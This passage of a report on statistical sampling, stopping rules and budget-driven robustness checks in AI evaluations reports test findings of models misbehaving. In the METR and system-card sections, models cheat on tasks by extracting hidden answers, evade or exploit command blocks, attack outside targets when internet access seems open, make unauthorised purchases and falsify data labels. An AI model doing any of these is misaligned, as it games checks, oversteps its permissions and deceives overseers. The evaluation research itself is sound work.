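With a standard deviation of 5 points across specifications, the margin of error for the mean of n draws is 1.96 × 5/√n. Setting it to 2 points gives n = (1.96 × 5/2)² ≈ 24. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many draws, or about 96. The size of the multiverse hardly matters, so a multiverse of 12,000 specifications with the same spread would also need about 96.

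Suppose each specification either supports the team's result or reverses it, for example because a score falls below a pass mark. If 5% of specifications reverse the result, one random draw misses them 95% of the time, and n independent draws all miss them with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 draws and 4.8% for 59, so the team needs at least 59 draws to have a 95% chance of finding a reversal.

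If none of the 60 sampled specifications reverses the result, the team can use the same formula to estimate how many of the 1,200 still might. If a share p of the specifications reverse the result, 60 draws will include no reversals with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%, or roughly 58 specifications. The team can therefore rule out larger shares with 95% confidence, but about 58 specifications could still reverse the result. Dividing 3 by the number of draws gives nearly the same answer (3/60 = 5%).

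Reversals may also be confined to a small part of the grid. One pair of wording and scenario variant, for example, covers 4 models × 3 graders = 12 specifications, or 1% of the total. Sixty random draws miss all 12 with probability 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes 299 draws, whereas a covering array includes every such pair in 100 runs.

To compare two models, the team draws from the 300 combinations of wording, scenario variant and grader, and runs both models on each combination drawn. If the same model does better in all of 60 draws, the other could still do better in up to 13 of the 300 combinations.

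### When draws are not independent, or scores are noisy

These formulas treat every draw as independent, as if the team could draw the same specification twice. Drawing without repetition from 1,200 specifications helps slightly: the team needs 57 draws instead of 59, and 60 draws without a reversal are compatible with up to 56 reversals in the full set instead of 58.

Shared outputs matter much more. A team can save money by running all three graders on every output, but its 60 specifications may then come from only 20 combinations of model, wording and scenario variant. If a reversal comes from the model's outputs and appears under every grader, the team has only 20 independent chances to see it. The chance of catching a reversal that affects 5% of combinations falls from 95% to 64%, and a sample with no reversals is compatible with a reversal rate of up to 14%.

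The formulas also assume that the team recognises every reversal it draws. With noisy scores, a specification whose true score is below the pass mark may score above it. If the team recognises only 80% of reversals, each draw finds one with probability 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, and the team needs 74 draws instead of 59. If it recognises half, it needs 119.

Noise also causes false alarms. If each sound specification has a 1% chance of looking like a reversal, 60 sound specifications will produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time. The team should rerun apparent reversals with new repeats and use the second score, because it selected the first one for being low. It should also rerun specifications that only just passed, since some may be missed reversals.

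Noise in the scores adds to their spread, so estimating the mean takes more draws. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the observed standard deviation rises from 5 to √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8, and a margin of 1 point takes 131 draws instead of 96. Errors that all specifications share, such as those from an unusually easy set of items, don't shrink with more draws.

### Stopping at a chosen precision

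A team seldom knows the standard deviation in advance. It can estimate it from a pilot and fix the number of draws, or it can keep going until its interval is narrow enough. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, gives a procedure of the second kind for repeated runs of coding evaluations:

1. Choose a minimum number of runs, a target width for the confidence interval and a budget.
2. Do the minimum number of runs and calculate the interval.
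3. While the interval is too wide and some budget remains, do one more run and recalculate.

Ortin ran two models on the 164 problems of HumanEval, with a minimum of 30 runs and a target confidence interval width of one percentage point. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stopped at 30 runs and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B at 67. Qwen's standard deviation between runs was 2.04 points, for which the usual formula gives (2 × 1.96 × 2.04/1)² ≈ 64 runs, close to the actual 67. Gemini's was 1.10 points, which requires only 19 runs, so it stopped at the minimum of 30. Giving both models 67 runs would have made Gemini's interval narrower than Ortin required.

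These intervals describe repeated runs of the same problems with the same prompts. To get an interval over specifications, a team can bootstrap its sample of, say, 60 specifications and take the middle 95% of the resampled averages. Liu and colleagues built a display that updates such intervals during a run, so analysts can stop when the estimates are good enough.

The bootstrap works well for a mean but badly for a worst case. No resample can contain a score below the lowest one observed, and 64% of resamples contain that lowest score. The lower end of the interval for the minimum is therefore the observed minimum, even if the true minimum is much lower.

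The 10th percentile is harder to estimate precisely than the mean. With 60 random draws, the interval from the second-lowest score to the eleventh-lowest has a 95% chance of containing it. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, this interval is about 5 points wide on average, twice as wide as the interval for the mean.

Stopping once the confidence interval is narrow enough can be unreliable when results are passes and failures, because the interval's width then depends on the pass rate. The simplest interval has zero width if every run has passed. A model with a true pass rate of 95% passes all of its first ten runs 60% of the time, so a rule that checked this interval after ten runs would often stop there and report 100%. Ortin instead uses the Wilson interval, which runs from 72% to 100% after ten passes out of ten. He also advises evaluators to assess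 the stopping rule and the interval's coverage together.

### Stopping when the result looks favourable

Stopping because of the result is a more serious problem. Suppose models A and B are equally good, the measured difference between them over 30 specifications has a standard error of 1 point, and the team hopes A will win. If A is ahead after 30 specifications, the team stops and reports the lead. Otherwise it runs 30 more and reports the average over all 60.

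A is ahead after the first batch half the time, and the team then stops. In another eighth of cases, A starts behind and the second batch puts it ahead, so the team reports A as the better model 62.5% of the time. A's average reported lead is 0.2 points, although the true difference is zero, because the team runs the second batch only when A is behind.

The same thing happens when a team waits for a significant result. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results arrived. Intervals designed to be wrong 5% of the time led to at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs. Statisticians have known about this effect since at least the 1960s. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen beforehand,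 and may lose it when the decision to stop depends on the results.

The simplest remedy is for the team to decide in advance when to check the results, such as after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 specifications, and to use a 99% interval each time. Each interval has a 1% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that any of the five misses is at most 5%. These intervals are only 31% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. Pocock's method accounts for the specifications shared between checks and widens the intervals by about 23%.

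A team that wants to look whenever it likes needs a *confidence sequence*. This is a series of intervals, one after each result, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a version that takes one line to calculate. After n results between 0 and 1, the interval is the running average plus or minus

bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

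Here δ is the total chance of error, such as 0.05, and δₙ is the part of it assigned to the nth look. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the parts never add up to more than δ, however long the team continues.

This formula assumes almost nothing about the scores, so its margin of error is wide. The margin is 9.5 percentage points after 1,000 results and 32 points after 60, and 32 points is too wide to be useful for a sample of specifications. Liu and colleagues rejected a similar bound for multiverses because it is better suited to databases with millions of records.

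### Betting against the opposite conclusion

Khosravi and Huo use a much more efficient method, based on an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit of capital and bets that model A is better than model B, staking half of the current capital on each item. The capital grows by half if only A is right, falls by half if only B is right, and otherwise stays the same.

If A is no better than B, these bets are fair or worse, so the capital does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The team can check after every item and declare A better as soon as the capital reaches 20. Eight wins in a row would be enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), as would ten wins and one loss. Khosravi and Huo average the capital of gamblers with five different stakes, because the best stake depends on the unknown gap between the models.

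Comparing all four models in the invented evaluation involves 12 claims of the form "this model is better than that one". A simple correction raises the target from 20 to 12 × 20 = 240 units. The method of Khosravi and Huo certifies every claim that this correction would, and sometimes more, because it tests whole orderings of the models. It also lets the team stop running a model once the question about that model is settled, such as whether it is in the top three.

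The guarantee holds for a fixed set of items or specifications if the team runs them in random order. For specifications, the team could shuffle the 300 combinations of wording, scenario variant and grader, and record which model leads in each. This would test whether A leads in more combinations than B.

Betting also shows that a team can safely check for reversals after every draw. If at least 5% of specifications reverse the result, a draw is clean at most 95% of the time, so a fair bet on a clean draw multiplies the stake by 1/0.95. A gambler who stakes everything each time turns one unit into 20 after 59 clean draws, the same number as before. The formula for bₙ would need about 4,200 clean results to support the same claim. A gambler who stakes everything loses it all at the first reversal. One who stakes half each time needs 116 clean draws to reach 20 units, but can recover from a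 reversal.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a stopping rule of this kind to failure rates. Sampling stops once the interval lies entirely above or below the permitted rate, which suits a decision about whether to release a model.

None of these methods corrects the running average. If the team stops when A's lead becomes convincing, the measured lead will tend to exceed the true one. The team should therefore report the interval and the stopping rule along with the average.

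### When the estimate stops moving

Many teams stop when new results no longer change the estimate much. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories, and sampled each prompt up to 100 times. Estimates of the failure rate levelled off after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Broadwater suggests adding samples only until the estimates stabilise.

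Each new sample has less effect on a running average, so the average levels off even while it is still imprecise. After 50 samples, the next one can change a prompt's estimated failure rate by at most 2 percentage points, but if the estimate is 10%, its margin of error is still about 8 points. The average over all 90 prompts is much more precise.

An estimate can be stable and still miss rare failures. A prompt that produces an unsafe answer 1% of the time has a 61% chance of giving 50 safe answers in a row. The estimated failure rate would then stay at zero throughout, yet the same prompt would produce about 1,000 unsafe answers in 100,000 uses. Fifty safe answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Broadwater adds that repeated answers may not be fully independent, for instance because of temporary conditions on the provider's servers, which would make these calculations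 too optimistic.

In his comparison of shallow and deep testing, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 with three samples per prompt. With 100 samples per prompt, 19.5% of Gemma's answers failed, compared with 7.8% of GPT-OSS's. The extra samples can't explain all of the worse results, because a small random sample has the same expected average as a large one. On the three-sample test's scale, the labels from the 100 samples would give Gemma about 0.88. The two tests probably also differed in some other way, perhaps in how they judged answers.

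More samples do reveal which prompts can fail. If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, three samples will all be safe 86% of the time, but 100 samples will all be safe only 0.6% of the time. So all four models had fewer failure-free prompts in the deeper test. The extra samples were cheap. Broadwater estimates that testing a model on 225 prompts costs $0.06 with three samples per prompt and $0.95 with 50.

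Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, made a similar check on the number of questions. They measured how much a model's behaviour changes when the same question is made more polite, made longer or given stray punctuation. They first drew 500 samples each of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. For five of their six measures, the variation between questions levelled off by 16, so they used 16 questions from each of six datasets.

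These prompts were different questions, which this report calls items, so the result is little help in deciding how many wordings a team needs. Levelling off also does not mean that an average is precise. On TruthfulQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.283 on a 0-to-1 measure of how much its answers changed, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between questions. With 16 questions, the standard error is 0.30/√16 = 0.075, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.44. As the sample grows, the estimated standard deviation settles at its true value, but the standard error of the average keeps shrinking. Omar and colleagues say that 16 is enough for typical behaviour but that rare or worst-case failures may need larger samples.

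### Letting early results choose the next run

So far, the results have only decided when to stop. In active learning, they also decide what to run next. *A guided multiverse study of neuroimaging analyses*, by Dafflon and colleagues (2022), used this approach on 544 ways of processing brain scans to predict a person's age. These *pipelines* combined 2 corrections for noise, 17 thresholds for counting brain regions as connected, and 16 measures of the resulting network. The search worked as follows:

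1. **Draw a map.** Dafflon and colleagues ran all 544 pipelines on scans from 50 people. For each pipeline, they calculated how similar every pair of people looked, which gave 1,225 similarities. A method called multidimensional scaling then placed pipelines with similar patterns close together.
2. **Start at random.** They picked 10 pipelines at random and measured how well each predicted age in another 198 people.
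3. **Predict the rest.** They fitted a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assumes nearby points have similar scores. It gives every pipeline a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is larger for pipelines far from any already tested.
4. **Choose the next run.** They looked for the point on the map with the highest value of predicted score + κ × uncertainty, and tested the pipeline closest to it.
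5. **Repeat** the previous two steps with the new result included.

The setting κ controls how strongly the search favors pipelines with uncertain scores. The search runs the pipeline with the highest value, which is its predicted score plus κ times its uncertainty. Suppose one pipeline has a predicted score of 70 and an uncertainty of 1, and another has a predicted score of 65 and an uncertainty of 4. With κ = 0.1, their values are 70.1 and 65.4, so the search runs the first and stays near the best results so far. With κ = 10, their values are 80 and 105, so it runs the second and learns about a part of the search space where its predictions are less certain.

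With κ = 10, Dafflon and colleagues sampled 50 (about 9%) of the 544 pipelines for predicting age. The predicted scores for all 544 had a rank correlation of 0.397 with the true scores. In a second test, which used 384 pipelines to distinguish autistic people from others, the correlation after 50 iterations was 0.55. Both correlations are fairly weak. There was also little difference to find among the age pipelines, whose average errors all lay between 2.22 and 2.62 years. With κ = 0.1, the search settled on a promising area sooner, but its predictions for the whole multiverse were much worse.

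A search can also pick a poor pipeline. Dafflon and colleagues repeated the autism search 20 times from different random starts and tested each chosen pipeline on people held out of the search. Two of the 20 scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Without the held-out data, lucky scores during the search could have hidden these failures.

The map is the hardest part to transfer to an AI evaluation. Running all 1,200 specifications once on each of five items would take 2,000 outputs, or $3,680 at the agent price of $1.84 each, and five right-or-wrong answers give little information about how similar two specifications are. A map based on the text of the prompts would cost almost nothing but, like PromptEval's embeddings, could put formats with very different scores side by side. Dafflon and colleagues suggest building a map on one large dataset and reusing it on others, which would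 spread the cost if specifications that behave alike in one evaluation also behave alike in the others.

### Searching for high scores spoils the average

Suppose 120 of the 1,200 specifications score 90 and the other 1,080 score 70. The true mean is 72. A search for high scores might use half its runs on those 120, and its results would then average 80. A search for failures would make the average too low in the same way.

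Round robin also favours some specifications, but the team can calculate each one's inclusion probability and correct the mean. In the search by Dafflon and colleagues, the next run depends on all the earlier scores, and a specification that looks bad may have no chance of selection, which weighting cannot correct. The team could instead average the Gaussian process's predictions over all 1,200 specifications, but the result would only be as accurate as the map. A high κ reduces the selection bias because the search then follows uncertainty more than scores, though it still favours isolated parts of the map.

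Adaptive choice also invalidates the earlier guarantees. The figure of 59 draws assumes random selection, and Khosravi and Huo require items to be chosen without using earlier results. So if an adaptive search finds no reversals, the team can't put an upper limit on how many remain.

One solution is to keep some randomness in every choice. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) constructs confidence sequences that remain valid when earlier results influence what to check next, as long as the evaluator knows the probability of each check. For example, the team could toss a coin before every run, using the specification the search picks on heads and drawing uniformly from all 1,200 on tails. Every specification then has at least a 1 in 2,400 chance of being chosen at each step, so the weights are defined, although some will be large and make the estimate noisy.

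Doing the two jobs in sequence is simpler. With a budget of 100 specifications, the team could draw 60 at random to estimate the mean and the limit on reversals, then use the search to choose the other 40. The random draws also give the Gaussian process its starting data. If the search finds a reversal and a rerun confirms it, the team knows that reversals exist. If the search finds none, the limit from the 60 random draws stays at about 58 of the 1,200.

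## How budgets decide which robustness checks get run

A *robustness check* repeats an evaluation with something changed, to see whether the conclusion holds. Checks that reuse stored outputs are usually much cheaper than those that need new ones. Suppose the team in the invented evaluation has run its 4 models as agents on 200 items, 5 times each, with one wording and one scenario variant, for $7,360. Computing a new statistic then takes only staff time, and adding another judge costs $200 at 5 cents per grading. Adding another wording or scenario variant, however, costs $7,560 including grading. Checking whether a result depends on the random seed used in training requires training the model again, which usually costs far more.

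If teams choose the cheapest checks, they will mostly vary graders and statistical methods. Readers of published robustness checks would then learn little about whether results hold when the wording, scenario or training changes, or when the run is repeated. They might call a safety result robust because it held under six graders, even though nobody had tried a second scenario.

The differences in cost between robustness checks are well documented. There is some direct evidence that teams respond to them, mostly from teams that explain what they left out. But it is only an inference that cheaper checks are overrepresented among published ones, and some recent evidence goes against it.

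### Where teams give cost as a reason

Kapoor and colleagues skipped a model because of its price. Graders can also be expensive, and Dücker and colleagues stopped testing a grading system for that reason.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the $100 subsets used to check new code for Inspect Evals can miss rare but important cases, and they call the cost caps arbitrary. They also leave out one dimension entirely, *elicitation*, which covers the prompting techniques and agent software that get the best performance out of a model. The best technique differs between models, so the choice of technique can change how they compare. They use none, partly because trying every technique would take too much computing and partly because they wanted to treat all models consistently.

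Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, faced the same problem earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers came to train each program only a few times per task as they moved to benchmarks that needed more computing, beginning with a collection of Atari games. Most papers compared average scores and ignored how much these might change with another set of training runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommended better statistics for small numbers of runs, such as confidence intervals and averages that are less sensitive to outliers. This makes sense when the computing budget doesn't allow more training, but these statistics are themselves checks that need little computing. A confidence interval shows how uncertain a result based on a few runs is, but narrowing it much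 takes more runs.

Skipping repeat runs can hide an agent's unreliability. Hugging Face cites results from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would succeed on all eight runs for only 0.6⁸ ≈ 1.7% of tasks. It must therefore be reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, which a single run of each cannot reveal. The team behind Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard has since paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

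### Three answers from one set of runs

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, did one robustness check by reusing existing runs (METR, 2026). It measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

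The time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In this report's terms, these are three options for the grader. Once somebody has identified the cheating, trying all three requires no new runs. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the standard method's interval contains neither of the other two estimates. Discarding the cheating attempts gives such a wide interval because it leaves several of the longest tasks with no data.

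METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art.

METR also believes that the agent software's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Testing this would have required rerunning the tasks, and METR doesn't report doing so. This fits the argument that budgets decide which checks get run, but METR doesn't give a reason.

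OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, has several checks of the same kind. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone create a biological threat. Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. But the model had refused to answer many of the questions, and counting refusals as correct raised the score to 90%, above the warning level. OpenAI uses the higher score because a refusal may hide what the model knows.

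On a test of medical answers for clinicians, OpenAI reports scores with and without a penalty for length. The penalty lowers Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol barely changes, from 4.1 points to 4.2.

### What system cards report

The table below covers six safety evaluations. The first five are in the Astra card, and outside organisations ran three of them. The last is Anthropic's main alignment audit, as described in *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. "Not stated" means that the detail is missing from the test's description in the main part of the Astra card.

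| Evaluation | Tasks or scenarios | Repeats | Wordings | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 54,218 past tasks | One new turn per model | Original conversations | One monitor |
| Response to a blocked command (OpenAI) | Number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Malicious instructions hidden in content (Gray Swan) | 1,810 attacks | Results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Not stated | Not stated |
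| Attacks on outside software projects (UK AI Security Institute) | Number not stated | 499 and 500 samples in total | Two descriptions of what is allowed | Not stated |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research) | One simulated research task | 10,000 runs for Astra, 100 for Sol | Baseline, plus prompts that explain the harm | Not stated |
| Behavioural audit (Anthropic) | About 1,150 | About 2 sessions per scenario | Chosen by an investigator model | One judge model |

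The second test measures whether an agent tries to get around a block after another model has blocked a command as unsafe. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra never did. It doesn't report the number of runs, so a reader can't calculate how high Astra's true rate could be. However, Sol went further and exploited gaps in the blocking system in 0.3% of runs. That implies at least 286 runs, because one run out of any fewer would round to 0.4% or more. If Astra had that many too, zero attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

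The evaluations in the first and last rows don't use the cheapest checks, since both cover many scenarios with one grader when fewer scenarios and more graders would cost less. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI had each model continue the same past tasks and used its own monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's, a 53% reduction. Accounting only for sampling error, the reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%.

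OpenAI checked whether the result depended on models noticing the test. When it dropped the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned that it might be a test, the reduction was 57%. But its account of the simulation gives no results from a second grader, even though having another judge reread the 107 flagged turns would cost very little. If that judge rejected 20 of Sol's flags and none of Astra's, the reduction would shrink to 36%. Finding misbehaviour that the monitor missed would cost more, because the judge would also have to read unflagged turns.

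The card also includes checks that needed new runs and couldn't be done by regrading existing samples. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Astra faces a difficult cybersecurity challenge and seems to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

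The test setup can also affect a comparison between models. OpenAI measured how often Sol and Astra caused unintended outcomes in office tasks, such as unauthorised purchases, with and without a policy telling the model when to ask for approval. Without the policy, Sol's rate was 18.8% and Astra's was 3.4%, a ratio of 5.5. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a ratio of 2.7. Someone who tested only one version would not have known how much Astra's safety advantage depended on the policy.

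Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing the behaviour. A hundred runs were enough to detect it in Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of them.

Price may still have been a reason to use simulated scenarios in these tests. In the UK institute's test, language models simulated every tool response, which is presumably much cheaper than building working computer networks. Safety is also a strong reason to simulate, since nobody should let a model attack real software projects. But simulation makes the results harder to interpret. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute doesn't yet know how far this influenced the attacks. A team can therefore afford many scenarios by making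 each one less realistic, so the number of scenarios in a test doesn't indicate how realistic they are.

### Explanations other than price

Time is the best-documented limit other than money. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. It still completed 30,000 runs of the labelling task, so the price of a run probably didn't limit its testing. According to OpenAI, Apollo thinks the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing period was so short and Astra mentioned being tested so often. The UK institute also cites limited time, and could not finish testing how well monitors catch Astra's misbehaviour in agent tasks.

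A larger budget would not have lengthened either window. Delaying a release to allow more testing costs revenue, but the developer bears that cost rather than the outside tester.

Some checks can't be run on any budget. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared how often Astra and the older GPT-5.5 mentioned being tested. Confidentiality can also keep a completed check from being published. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

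Staff time matters too, and price lists for model use don't include it. The most labour-intensive part of Anthropic's assessment of OpenAI's models used an automated auditing agent. The agent conducts the conversations, but according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, people wrote the scenarios by hand. A team with plenty of computing and few people can therefore run another session of an existing scenario more easily than it can add a new one.

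Teams may also skip a check because they have good reason to think it matters less. Messing found that one or two factors usually explained most of the variance, most often the choice of judge, while temperature and further repeats mattered much less. If this holds generally, teams should test judges early even if every check costs the same. Readers then couldn't tell from a record full of judge comparisons whether teams had chosen checks by price or by importance.

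But Messing's safety study can't settle which it is, because its judges all rated the same stored set of responses, so it could not measure the effect of new scenarios or new runs of the models. The evidence that judges matter most in safety ratings comes from this study, which varied only the cheap dimensions.

A team can also rely on tests of an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Such a comparison could justify running fewer new tests, even if the budget allowed more, as long as the two models fail in similar ways.

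These explanations overlap, and a few system cards can't separate them. A better test would take many evaluations, list the checks each team could have run and their prices, and have experts rate each check's importance without knowing its price. If expensive checks were missing more often than cheap checks of equal importance, price would be a more likely explanation. The study would also need to record deadlines and access, because expensive checks often take a long time.

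### Unrun checks and unreported results

If a team skips a check because its budget is too small, the unknown result could have been favourable or unfavourable. This differs from running several checks and reporting only the favourable ones, which makes the published result look better than it should.

Messing cites *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) for a documented case of the second kind. The paper examines Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would still be about 2 standard errors above the average by luck. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's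 lead would be genuine.

Small budgets make this kind of selection easier, because a score based on one specification depends more on luck. Messing estimates that averaging over more sources of variation can narrow the range open to gaming by roughly 43%. Cost can also lead to selection without any intent to mislead. A team that tries three cheap judges and likes the result might decide that new scenarios aren't worth $7,560 each, when it might have paid for them if it had disliked the result.

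Readers can't tell these cases apart when a scenario check is missing. METR's three time horizons are useful partly because METR published all of them. If it had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers could not have known that another treatment of the same runs gives more than 270 hours.

### Whether outsiders can fill the gaps

If developers leave out the expensive checks, independent evaluators could in principle run them. Researchers from the EvalEval Coalition argue in a Hugging Face article that cost increasingly prevents this. They say academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run into technical problems, and conclude that whoever can pay for the evaluation decides what goes on the leaderboard. Comparing six agents on PaperBench with three runs each, for example, would cost more than $150,000.

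This argument is probably right for most university groups. A group that can afford only one run of an expensive benchmark has no money left to vary the scenario, so its result will have the same gaps as the developer's. The argument is weaker for government institutes. The same article reports that the UK institute recently ran millions of agent steps for one line of research, and the institute's main complaint about the Astra tests was lack of time. Time and access can matter more than money for evaluators that a developer invites in.

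*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) explains why putting off expensive tests is risky. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when they use more compute on each one, so finding out what a new model can do is expensive. Cottier suggests that thorough and timely testing could cost millions of dollars a year. But the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, so a capability that only well-funded testers can examine today may soon be available to many people.

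If the price of a new scenario variant fell at those rates, the $7,360 of outputs would cost between about $8 and $820 a year later. A team on a small budget might reasonably want to wait, but by then many more people could be using the capability, so any failure the scenario revealed could already be widespread.

Waiting for prices to fall also might not answer the original question. Cottier's figures give the price of reaching a certain score with any model, and next year's cheapest model at that score may be a new one. Two models with the same score can behave differently when the scenario changes, so testing the cheap one later doesn't show how the expensive one behaved. Cottier is also unsure whether prices will keep falling this fast.

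### Changing which checks get run

One remedy is for the team to publish its list of 1,200 specifications, the sampling method, the number of draws and the random seed before it has any results. Anyone can then reproduce the draw and see whether the team dropped a specification. This makes selective reporting much harder, but it doesn't increase the budget, and the team could still publish a plan that samples only graders and never tests a scenario.

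The team could also choose a seed that gives a convenient sample. Suppose it knows from earlier work that one wording causes trouble. A random draw of 60 specifications leaves out any particular wording about 4% of the time, so the team could find a seed that omits the troublesome one after a couple of dozen tries. It can prevent suspicion of this by committing to use a number it doesn't control as the seed, such as the result of a public lottery to be drawn the following week.

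Another remedy is to set aside part of the budget, before comparing prices, for dimensions that need new outputs. This doesn't always take extra money. In the invented evaluation, running all 5 scenario variants once costs $7,360, the same as running one variant 5 times. The team would lose its measure of the noise between runs, but it could get a rough one by rerunning 20 items once under every variant, which takes 400 outputs and costs $736.

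The reserved money may go to a dimension that turns out not to matter. A pilot can reduce this risk if, as Messing advises, it varies whatever will vary when people use the system. That should include scenarios, even if the team can afford only a few items for each. If the pilot varies only judges and wordings, the team will have no evidence about whether to spend money on anything else.

Teams could also list the checks they did not run. For each dimension, the list would give the options considered, the options run and the reason for leaving out the rest. An entry might read "scenario variants: 5 considered, 1 run; each further variant would cost $7,560". Readers could then see whether a check was left out because of money, time, access or a judgement about importance, and an outside funder could see how much it would cost to run. The lists would also provide the data for the study of prices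 described above.

A list like this depends on the team's honesty, since a team could describe an unfavourable check as one it never ran. It works better alongside a plan published in advance, because readers can compare the two. It should also include checks the team ran but did not publish, with a reason for each. A developer that can't release a check's details for security reasons could still state that the check exists.

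The last remedy is to share outputs. Hugging Face describes how a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks. Most of them publish a single accuracy figure without the prompt, agent software or random seed, so nobody else can build on the runs. The EvalEval Coalition's project *Every Eval Ever* offers a shared format for results, with tools to check files and convert them from common evaluation software, including Inspect. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection.

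Abbas and colleagues propose something similar, a database of trusted evaluation logs that records where each one came from. Poor records have made extra work for their volunteers, who check new code by trying to get within 5% of published results. The volunteers often have to investigate mismatches because the original researchers didn't publish details such as the temperature.

Hugging Face's own figures don't clearly support its claim that using each result from the expensive benchmarks twice would save more than every method of shrinking benchmarks combined. Using every result twice would halve the cost, while the filter for medium-difficulty tasks saves 50% to 71% on agent benchmarks. The case for sharing results is stronger for benchmarks that require training, which have no general shrinking method. Sharing also keeps every item, including the rare failures that a filter might remove.

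Some outputs are hard to share. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and make those models' scores misleading. Logs of successful cyberattacks could help attackers, and OpenAI withheld the names of products in which Astra found unpatched flaws. Developers may also refuse to release a model's full reasoning, which a later grader might need.

Sharing runs could even shift published checks further towards the cheap ones, because it doesn't make new scenarios, wordings or repeats any cheaper. Hugging Face, however, expects groups to stop repeating the baseline and spend the savings on new variations. A funder could make that more likely by paying for new runs only where the shared collection has none.
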